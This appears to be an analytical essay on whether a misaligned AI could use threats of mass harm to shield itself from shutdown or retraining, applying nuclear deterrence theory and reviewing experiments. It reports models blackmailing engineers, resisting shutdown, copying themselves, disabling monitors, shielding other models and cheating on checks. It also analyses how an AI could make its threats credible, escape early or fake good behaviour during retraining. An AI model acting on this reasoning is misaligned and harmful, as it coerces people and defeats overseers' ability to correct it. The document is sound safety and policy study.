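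An AI that has found many flaws could overcome this problem, since it can reveal one and still have others to use. Repairs to industrial equipment can also take months. A demonstration would be more convincing if governments thought the AI could find flaws faster than engineers could repair them. Recent hacking tests would make that easier to believe.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a method from cooperative AI research in which a party reveals a secret it would otherwise keep, on condition that doing so can't leave it worse off. To use this method to back up a threat, an AI would need a guarantee that engineers wouldn't repair the flaw it had shown them, and no sensible government would give one. A person can sometimes use cryptography to prove that they know a secret without revealing it, so in principle an AI might prove that a program had a flaw without showing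 where. But engineers who knew that the program was unsafe could still disconnect it.

If an AI refused to prove its threat, governments couldn't safely treat that as a sign it was bluffing. Economists call the usual reasoning "unravelling": people with something good to show will show it, so everyone else assumes the worst about those who stay quiet. This reasoning fails when showing the thing destroys its value, as it could with a cyber weapon. An AI with a real cyber weapon might therefore refuse to prove its claim, as might an AI with nothing.

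Biological weapons are somewhere between bombs and cyber weapons. A sample would let defenders start work on tests and vaccines, but this takes much longer than repairing most software, and the AI might have other weapons. Patel suggested to Shulman that the AI could demonstrate its ability by releasing something harmless that turns everybody blue. That would be quite close to a nuclear test. It would show that the AI could design an agent, get it made and spread it, but not that it had a deadly one ready.

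An AI could prove its scientific skill more easily than it could prove that a weapon exists. Solving a famous problem in biology would demonstrate the skill, but RAND's work on extinction suggests that governments would have better reason to doubt that anyone had built the weapon.

### Why an AI might not carry out its threat

A weapon that killed most people would kill most of those who run power stations, repair cooling systems and make chips. An AI that still depended on these workers would soon lose its electricity, so governments might reasonably conclude that its threat to use such a weapon was a bluff.

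Nuclear states also have trouble making their threats to each other believable. But a government whose cities are already burning has little left to lose and may want revenge. People often take revenge even when it does them great harm, and because everyone knows this, threats of retaliation are easier to believe.

Nobody knows whether an AI would carry out a threat to retaliate. An AI facing shutdown may have nothing to lose, but if it cares only about what it can still achieve, killing people after it has lost would gain it nothing. It would have a better reason to retaliate if some copies were likely to survive and benefit from its reputation for carrying out threats.

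An AI could also make a smaller threat. If it threatened a few cities instead of most of humanity, it could carry out the threat and still have people to run its power stations. But the threat would have to be much more believable. If the threatened damage (D) is 1,000 units, the threat protects a gain that harms the defender by 10 units as long as the defender thinks the probability of the AI carrying it out (p) is above 1 percent. If D is 100, p has to be above 10 percent.

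Shulman replies that the AI might stop needing people. He imagines a remote "seed", equipment that could rebuild an industrial economy after a catastrophe and let some copies of the AI start again. Once AIs have such seeds, he told Patel, "there's nothing stopping them" from using weapons of mass destruction, even in a war that destroys nearly everything else.

He compared the seed to digital storage, which lets people carry a library's worth of text without the building and the books. Flexible machines, something like future 3D printers, might similarly replace many specialised factories. They could be much worse than today's factories, as long as they made new parts faster than old ones wore out. A hypothetical seed that lost 10 percent of its equipment each year and made 12 percent would grow by 2 percent a year. It would double in about 35 years, which might be acceptable to a patient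 AI.

Shulman stressed how demanding this would be, given the supply chains behind modern chips. He mentioned engineered organisms as a possible shortcut, because living things reproduce quickly and might be designed to do physical work or even compute. He was less sure of that route and preferred to base his argument on methods that needed fewer new inventions.

Timing further weakens the reply, because the AI's threat would be least believable when it most needed protection. An AI that makes open threats because it can't wait is unlikely to have finished building a self-sufficient economy, and it wants the shield partly so that it can build one.

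### Whether it would hold back if people obeyed

A government gains nothing by giving in if the catastrophe comes anyway. Students of bargaining often illustrate this kind of problem with a used car. The buyer can't rely on an honest owner's word that the car runs well, because the owner of a bad car would say the same. An AI that really meant to leave people alone would have the same problem as the honest owner, because an AI that meant to cause the catastrophe anyway would make the same promise.

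The tolerance rule can include this doubt. Let b be the chance that the catastrophe happens even though the defender has given in. Giving in then costs L + b × D, and resisting still costs p × D, so the defender tolerates the gain when

L < (p − b) × D

Suppose L is 10, D is 1,000 and p is 2 percent. If the defender trusts the AI completely, the right-hand side is 20, which is more than L, so the defender gives in. If it thinks b is 1.2 percent, the right-hand side falls to 8, which is less than L, so it resists.

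If an AI needs people, its threat is harder to believe and its promise easier, because it has a reason to keep them alive. A seed would reverse both effects. Suppose self-sufficiency raised p from 2 percent to 10 percent and b from zero to 9.5 percent. The threat would be five times as believable, but (p − b) × D would fall from 20 to 5, and a government that would have given in before would now fight.

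How far b rises depends on what the AI wants. Shulman points out that a powerful AI might give up very little by sparing people, and if governments believed this, b could stay low. But the AI might keep its promise at first and break it once it had become more powerful.

Nuclear states rarely have trouble convincing an opponent that they won't attack if it complies. At Kargil, India didn't have to wonder whether Pakistan would launch its missiles even if India didn't try to retake the peaks. Pakistan wanted to go on existing next to India, and India could retaliate if Pakistan launched anyway.

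### Whose word counts

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter offering to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. In a second letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge, but they knew which government they were dealing with. Kennedy could publicly accept the first offer and expect Moscow to carry it out.

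The people nearest to a weapon don't always control it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many of its nuclear missiles were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the means to launch them, so a threat from Kyiv to fire them would have been hard to believe.

When an AI makes a threat, it may be unclear who is speaking. Copies of a model start out identical, but they may make different decisions because they receive different instructions and information. Developers also replace models every few months. A new version might not keep a promise that an old one made, and a copy that has lost contact with the others might have no record of it.

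Goldstein thinks AIs could learn to act together. They could hold votes online, pool money in cryptocurrency, and use cyberattacks to punish AIs that broke the rules. He imagines them starting with something small, such as a strike against a company that employs AI workers, and later setting up their own police and taxes.

He adds that AIs could fight people without a common government, as guerrillas do. They could, but bargaining without one would be harder. A scattered guerrilla movement can keep up a war for years, but it may have nobody who can promise that all its fighters will stop.

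Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they would find it hard to combine against people. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which twenty people could overpower a man with six bullets, but only if they acted together. The proposal might well prevent some attacks, but it would also give governments less reason to think that a truce offered by one AI would be kept by the others.

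Copies of a single AI might predict one another's decisions far better than ministers and generals can, and none of them would need to win an election or worry about a coup. If the copies stayed alike, their joint promise could be more reliable than a government's. But to believe it, people would have to know that the copies were alike, and they couldn't inspect copies they hadn't found.

### How to make a threat harder to take back

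Schelling spent much of his career studying how to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. His answer was that the threatener can give up some of its own freedom. For example, an army with a river behind it can burn the bridge so that it can't retreat. An enemy who sees this knows the army will have to fight.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives another well-known example, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One of them throws his steering wheel out of the car. The other now has to swerve, provided he saw it happen.

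A threatener can also make the response automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to get a launch order through even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But it kept the system secret for years, which wasted much of its value as a threat.

Schelling's most useful idea for nuclear states was the threat that leaves something to chance. He pictured mountain climbers roped together near a cliff. None of them can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where any of them might slip. Similarly, a nuclear state can make a believable threat just by keeping a crisis going. If the crisis has a 0.1 percent chance of getting out of control each day, the chance over 20 days is about 2 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰), the value of p in the earlier example.

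An AI could make this kind of threat quite easily, because software accidents are easy to imagine. A copy could lose contact with the others, or mistake a repair for an attack. But the climbers can end their danger by stepping back from the edge once they agree. If many copies of an AI could release a weapon by mistake, the danger would last as long as the weapon existed, even if everyone obeyed. Much of the added risk would therefore be there whether governments obeyed (b) or refused (p), which would give them little reason to obey.

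### Whether software can commit more firmly than people

A president who has promised to retaliate can change his mind at the last minute, but a simple program will do what its code specifies, and other people can read the code in advance. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can take the other player's code as input. If both players submitted a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise don't", they would cooperate, even in a game where each would normally have reason to cheat.

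*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* draws on this work to suggest that AI systems may be able to show each other their private information more easily than people can, partly because they consist of code that machines can read. That could help them reach deals. But the ability to make firm commitments also makes threats more credible, and some of those commitments may be credible only if humans can't cancel them.

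*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* likewise treats commitment as a means of either cooperation or coercion. Its example is two elected representatives who leave the details of a public budget to their AI assistants. If one assistant forces the other to give way by committing first, the money may be spent in a way that neither the voters nor the representatives would have chosen.

The argument works much better for simple programs than for current AI models. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read to predict what it will do in a crisis. An AI could write a short, readable program and connect it to a weapon. But to believe the threat, a government would have to know that the program it had seen was the one running and that the weapon was real. If the AI let inspectors check, they would also learn what to disconnect.

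An AI that could rewrite its own software might also be able to delete a program that committed it to a threat, so it would have to prove that it had given up that ability. People who controlled the computer could also change the program. Software commitments therefore seem most useful between AI systems that can inspect each other openly. An AI that had to hide from governments would find them much harder to use.

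### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would make threats to protect themselves. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair if the company went ahead with the replacement.

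Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die.

The researchers said they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and they called the scenario with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". A model in a real company would usually have other options, such as objecting to the decision or asking someone else to review it.

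Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute went further in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing such studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the answers they hoped for. They think the blackmail scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. They compare the model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone after the show.

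Anthropic's later work partly supports them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though it still behaved badly under its own name.

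Unlike an actor with a prop gun, an AI agent that was playing a role could do real harm, for example by sending an email from a real account. If an AI with a real weapon carried out a threat because that was how the story usually went, the result would be just as bad. It also might not consider that it still needed people to make its chips. The argument that a dependent AI is probably bluffing depends on the AI acting in its own interest, and these experiments give some reason to doubt that it would.

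Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that, after the company changed its training, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail in the original test. But a perfect score on one test may not mean much. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios very similar to the test could bring its blackmail rate close to zero without making it behave equally well in unfamiliar ones.

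Models may also have learned about the test. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario, most of the models refused or hedged. It concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tried to build more realistic tests. They wrote 35 scenarios set in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, without the extreme urgency of the 2025 tests, and ran each one 25 times on ten models. During ordinary office tasks, the agent came under pressure from a threat to its position or goals, such as a planned shutdown, and had an opportunity to respond improperly. The researchers then removed the pressure, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which five of the models misbehaved.

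| Model | Pressure and opportunity | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The last column answers part of the criticism, since models hardly ever misbehaved without a reason. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also less than half its 2025 blackmail rate, which fits the view that the older scenario pushed models towards bad behaviour. But the two rates measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted many kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage, and used another AI model to do the scoring.

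There has also been at least one real case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. In the researchers' own new simulations, some models secretly altered work they objected to. Others made unauthorised changes and then told their colleagues, which is closer to a fait accompli than to a threat. The researchers warn against ranking models by these results, because they were looking for failures and ran each scenario only 20 times per model.

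The experiments show that some models can recognize when a secret gives them power over a person, and that some will use it. But a threat to one person is easy to make believable. The model in the email test already had the secret and could prove it by quoting a message. Carrying out the threat would have taken one more email and wouldn't have damaged anything the model needed. The engineer had no way to ensure that the model would keep the secret, but many people pay human blackmailers without that assurance.

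To threaten a whole society, an AI would need a weapon that someone has to build, and carrying out the threat could destroy the AI's own power supply. The experiments didn't test whether a model would go that far. They measured how often models made threats, not how often models would carry one out after the victim refused or how often a real victim would give in. The experiments are decent evidence that a future AI might try to use catastrophic leverage, but almost no evidence that governments would believe its threats.

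### When disbelief causes the disaster

Governments might also be wrong to disbelieve a threat. Goldstein argues that wars between humans and AIs could start because the two sides disagree about who would win. He uses Fearon's bargaining model, in which a deal is possible only if both sides' estimates of the outcome are close enough.

Suppose that a war would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake and both sides think the AI has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 0.4 of the total to each side (0.5 × 0.8), so a deal that avoids war leaves an extra 0.2 to share. If the humans are instead certain they would win, they will want at least 0.8 from a deal. If the AI thinks its own chance is above 25 percent, it will want more than 0.2, and no deal can satisfy both.

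Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such a disagreement. Tests of AI systems often consist of questions with right answers, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. AIs may behave unexpectedly in new situations and make decisions far faster than people can follow. Their reasoning is also hard to read, which would matter a great deal to governments judging a threat. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted to understand the motives of AI agents that never communicated.

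An AI's written reasoning may not show whether its threat is real. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 percent of runs but showed a full understanding of the situation in only about 30 percent of its responses. So some of its misconduct came without a clear statement of what it was doing or why. A government that searched an AI's reasoning for proof of intent might find none, even if the AI meant to carry out its threat.

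Goldstein acknowledges that two sides won't necessarily disagree about something just because it is hard to measure, since they could be equally unsure. But he expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks many people will refuse to accept that an AI can be a serious opponent. Both sides will also have reason to bluff. Greater intelligence may not solve this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that bargaining often fails because each side gains by hiding what it knows, and a cleverer negotiator has the same incentive.

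The tolerance rule shows how doubt could lead to disaster. In the earlier example, with L at 10, D at 1,000 and p at 2 percent, the defender was better off tolerating the gain. If a government sees only a one in four chance that the weapon works, it will put p at 0.5 percent. Then p × D falls from 20 to 5, and the government resists to save 10. But its doubts don't change the weapon, so the real expected loss is still 20.

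Governments might also make the opposite mistake. Films and novels have prepared people to believe in murderous machines, and a frightened government might give in to an AI that had no weapon. When D is very large, a threat can work even if officials think the AI probably won't carry it out. With these numbers a 1 percent chance is enough, and officials may find it hard to be 99 percent sure that a very capable AI is bluffing.

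Goldstein recommends better tests of what AI systems can do, more research into how they reason, and war games that involve them. These would help governments recognize a bluff. They would also make a real threat easier to believe, which could prevent a disastrous mistake but would help the AI keep what it had taken.

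## The human power to shut down or retrain

A government that believes an AI's threat may still be able to shut the AI down or retrain it. The AI may be running on machines that belong to the people it threatens, who can turn them off. If they also have its weights, they may be able to train it to pursue different goals. No opponent of a nuclear state has had these options. In 1999, for example, India could not switch off Pakistan's missiles or change the goals of the generals who commanded them.

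The closest nuclear equivalent of a shutdown is a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can use them. Leaders have rarely trusted one to work. During the Cuban missile crisis, American commanders told President Kennedy that they couldn't promise to destroy every Soviet missile on the island, and he chose a naval blockade.

Retraining has an even weaker parallel. A new government can decide that it doesn't want the arsenal it inherited. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. But its own government made that decision, and foreigners could only press for it.

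### What a shutdown has to disarm

Catastrophic leverage becomes a shield only if it survives a shutdown. Let s be the probability that resistance disarms the AI safely, so that it can no longer carry out its threat. The catastrophe can then follow only if disarming fails, and the defender tolerates the gain when

L < (1 − s) × p × D

In the earlier example, L was 10, D was 1,000 and p was 2 percent, so the defender expected to lose 20 by resisting and gave in. If s, the chance of safe disarmament, is 60 percent, the expected harm falls to 8, which is less than L, so the defender resists. With these numbers, the shield fails once s passes 50 percent. A nuclear state with missile submarines at sea keeps s close to zero.

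Turning off an AI doesn't necessarily disarm it. Shutting it down ends the threat if the AI has to send the attack commands itself. But if it has arranged for a weapon to go off unless it keeps sending a signal, like an AI version of the Soviet Perimeter system, the shutdown causes the catastrophe.

A failed shutdown could also make things worse, because an AI that survives one attempt has less reason to wait for the next. If failure raised p from 2 percent to 5 percent, the expected harm at s = 0.6 would be 20 again, and the defender would do better to leave the AI alone.

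### Stopping, withdrawing, retraining and removing

People who talk about "switching off" an AI can mean several things, and each needs different powers.

Stopping a system means ending the processes that are running now. People have to notice the problem, be willing to act, and control the machines, either through software the AI hasn't compromised or by cutting the power. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a stop depends as much on institutions as on a switch, because the law has to settle who may use it and on what evidence.

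One of Perez's examples is a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that the system was not stopped in about 80 percent of them. For agents, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop the system, while for informational and economic harms it was mostly the legal authority to do so. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance instruments that Perez surveyed contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

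The problem may also be getting harder to notice. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

Withdrawing a model means cutting off its users. The developer can do this only while it controls access to the model, and it loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Because withdrawal leaves the model intact on the developer's own computers, it protects the public from misuse but doesn't by itself stop an AI that is acting against its developer.

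Retraining means changing a model's behaviour by changing its weights. To do this, people need a copy of the weights, computing power and some way to tell whether the change has worked. They also have to replace the copies already running, since retraining one copy doesn't change the others.

Removing escaped copies is hardest, because people have to find every copy and get access to machines that belong to strangers, often in other countries. The AI may be able to start again from a single missed copy, although it would need many chips to do much.

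### When developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work more than once in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. Its post *Path to Astra* says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved.

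The same month, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead in November.

Other organisations stopped too. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, three days after Fable's public release. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents acted against real people outside their task.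 The institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

These cases are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time or revenue for safety. They are much weaker evidence about s, because in each case people still controlled the machines and nobody had to worry that an AI would kill anyone in retaliation. Most of the stops were also brief, and the developers could recover much of what they lost once work resumed.

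### Whether models resist shutdown

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its researchers gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent.

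The reported rates at which Grok 4 resisted shutdown differ. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives a rate of about 90 percent even under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, which may explain the difference. Chin also reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again, and that some resistance appeared in a later test with a robot.

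Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so a model that first tried to save its work failed. The table shows how often Gemini complied in each version, over 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance (percent) |
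|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7 |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84 |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths problems | 100 |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100 |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100 |

The researchers then tried the clarified instructions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither resisted in 500 runs. They concluded that the earlier resistance came from confusion over which instruction mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, since it often included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they accept that models may have a mild preference for staying on.

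One commenter on DeepMind's post suggested that the models may have understood that shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, but given priority to a clear order. On this view, developers could forbid each kind of bad behaviour they thought of, but the reasoning behind it would remain and might grow stronger with training on longer tasks. Someone who worked on the experiment answered that wanting to finish a particular task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the results give little evidence of such a drive.

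DeepMind's explanation fits this experiment better. But the reader's worry matters more for an AI that is already making threats, because such an AI no longer treats human orders as its top priority, so a clearer order won't help much.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an AI that cares about what people want should take an urgent shutdown request as a sign that it may be about to do serious harm, and should then prefer to be off. This is a good reason to expect many imperfect AIs to accept shutdown. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of an AI that has threatened to release a plague, because that AI already knows that people object.

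Chin describes tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and learned that it would soon be replaced. The model tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of these tests. In other tests, it tried to disable the system that monitored it about 5 percent of the time when it had a strong goal, and under 1 percent of the time when it didn't. Apollo was testing whether the model could scheme when pushed, and didn't claim to measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

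Models may also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that, in tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash kept another model from being shut down in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had worked together well. A DeepMind team had found that scheming nearly disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, but Song, one of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. If the result holds up outside the laboratory, it would weaken plans to have one AI monitor another, because the monitor might be slow to report a problem.

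### Whether a model could copy itself out of reach

For a model, self-replication means setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. It matters here because a shutdown works best when people know where all the copies are.

AISI tests for this with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. AISI first published the tests with results for five leading models, and concluded that none was a credible threat. The models could do many of the separate steps, though some only where security was simple. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and to keep copies running for long.

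In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI explains that a model that can't do all the steps in the tests probably can't replicate, but one that can do each step might still fail to put them together.

These results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot at hacking since then. In October 2026, a technology blogger reported Anthropic's warning that models could soon copy themselves onto small devices without a data centre (Ganglani, 2026, *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*). Such a copy would be much weaker than the original, but it might be able to maintain a threat, since sending a signal takes far less computing power than designing a weapon.

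### Whether people could retrain it

The best recent evidence on retraining comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic released in August 2026. They set up AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in other models. They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs.

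Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. A separate AI monitor checked the agents' code for cheating, and the researchers hid one test for each fault from the agents.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also outperformed the original on all ten hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while methods that human researchers proposed closed 20 percent. The comparison isn't fair to the humans, because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure came from the best of about 150 attempts.

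Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports an experiment that is more directly relevant to a dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, that had not yet had most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had the company's full training. So a weaker AI that people trust more might be able to correct a stronger one.

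This is encouraging, but correcting an AI that is threatening people would be different. The researchers had the model's weights and tests for each fault, and the model wasn't trying to stop them. An AI could make such a threat only if its developers' tests had already missed something important, which does happen. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

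The agents themselves sometimes cheated. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4 percent. The researchers didn't test whether the corrections would survive heavy further training on other tasks, and they checked only a few of the abilities their methods might have damaged.

An AI that knew about the retraining might also behave well until it was over. People would then wrongly believe they had disarmed it, and the value of s they used in the tolerance rule would be far too high. A government facing a real threat would therefore probably want to shut the AI down first, then study a stored copy with no outside connections.

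### RAND's three last resorts

Ordinary shutdown depends on knowing which machines to turn off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do if an AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and considered three options that might work worldwide and at short notice.

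The most drastic option is an electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads exploding high above the Earth can send out a burst of energy that damages electronics and power grids below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then it might not work, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field's strength tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection.

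The pulse would also do enormous damage to people, who might need their own computers and electricity to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might retaliate if there were no prior agreement. Trying to break an AI's shield could therefore start a nuclear war, and real nuclear shields depend on people fearing such a war.

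A global internet shutdown would aim to keep the AI's copies from spreading or working together. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. The United States has more influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses than over this physical infrastructure, because American organisations run most of the directory's main servers. Shutting the directory down would inconvenience people more than a capable AI, which could use the numbers directly. Even if a shutdown contained the AI, people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

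Vermeer's last option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread quickly and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. The other would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But to win, it might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

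Vermeer thinks AI tools look somewhat more promising than the other two, though highly speculative, and he concludes that none of the options is reliable. He recommends preventing the situation and agreeing on plans with other countries in case prevention fails. That seems right, and it means s depends heavily on timing. It could be high while an AI is still in a few known data centres and might be close to zero after the AI has spread. But Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers. A less capable one would be easier to cut off from electricity and spare parts, even if it had copies everywhere.

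### The pressure to act first

The power to disarm an opponent can make that opponent more dangerous. A state whose missiles are easy to destroy may fire them early in a crisis because it expects to lose them. Schelling used the example of an armed homeowner and an armed burglar who surprise each other at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

An AI that expects people to replace it could be in the same position. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, who expects AI systems "to act preemptively to preserve their own existence" whatever their goals. A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, imagines a model whose developers want it to design its successor. The model doesn't know how to make the successor share its goals, so it decides escaping is safer.

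People have a reason to hurry too. Suppose s is 0.9 while the AI is in one data centre and 0.4 after it has spread. With the earlier numbers, the expected harm from resisting is 2 now and 12 later. A government that would resist now would have to give in once the AI had spread, so it should act now. An AI that can make the same calculation has a reason to leave the data centre before the government acts.

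Still, it isn't obvious what an AI would gain by using its weapon first. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles that would be used to retaliate, but releasing a plague doesn't stop a technician from turning off the servers the same day, and it kills people the AI may need. It would make more sense for the AI to attack the shutdown system, escape, or announce its threat before everything was ready. The pressure to act first is therefore more likely to lead to an early escape or a badly prepared threat than to an immediate massacre, although an AI that misjudged its position might do something worse.

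Nuclear rivals eased this pressure by building secure second-strike forces. People can't do the same with a misaligned AI, because letting it protect its weapon would give it the shield. They could try to hide a planned shutdown from it, but an AI that reads its developers' messages may find out anyway, and one that expects a surprise shutdown has reason to be on guard all the time.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

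Conitzer proposes removing an AI's reason to avoid shutdown by making shutdown its main goal. The AI's second goal is useful work, which it pursues only because it can't yet shut itself down.

The AI would run inside two barriers. Developers deliberately make the inner barrier weak, so that any ability dangerous enough to worry them would also let the AI through. Behind it is a simple button that turns the AI off. The outer barrier, between the AI and the rest of the world, is as strong as they can make it. An AI that became too capable would break through the inner barrier, press the button and shut down. Conitzer compares this to the safety valve on a boiler, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

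For example, developers might worry that the AI could get unrestricted access to the internet. They could set up a public web page and shut the AI down as soon as it visited. If the AI ever gained that access, it would visit the page to get itself shut down.

If this worked, it would remove much of the pressure to act first, since the AI would welcome what people threatened to do. It would also give an AI that hides its abilities a reason of its own to reveal them.

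Conitzer acknowledges several risks. Developers have to guess which abilities are dangerous, and they may miss one. The AI might look for a more certain way to end its existence, such as blowing up the world, or it might first act to make sure nobody turned it back on. Training might also give it a different goal from the one its developers intended, in which case the valve would fail when people needed it.

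People could also defeat the valve. If a profitable AI kept switching itself off, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier until the shutdowns stopped. Conitzer suggests studying each shutdown before trying again, but a company racing its rivals might not wait.

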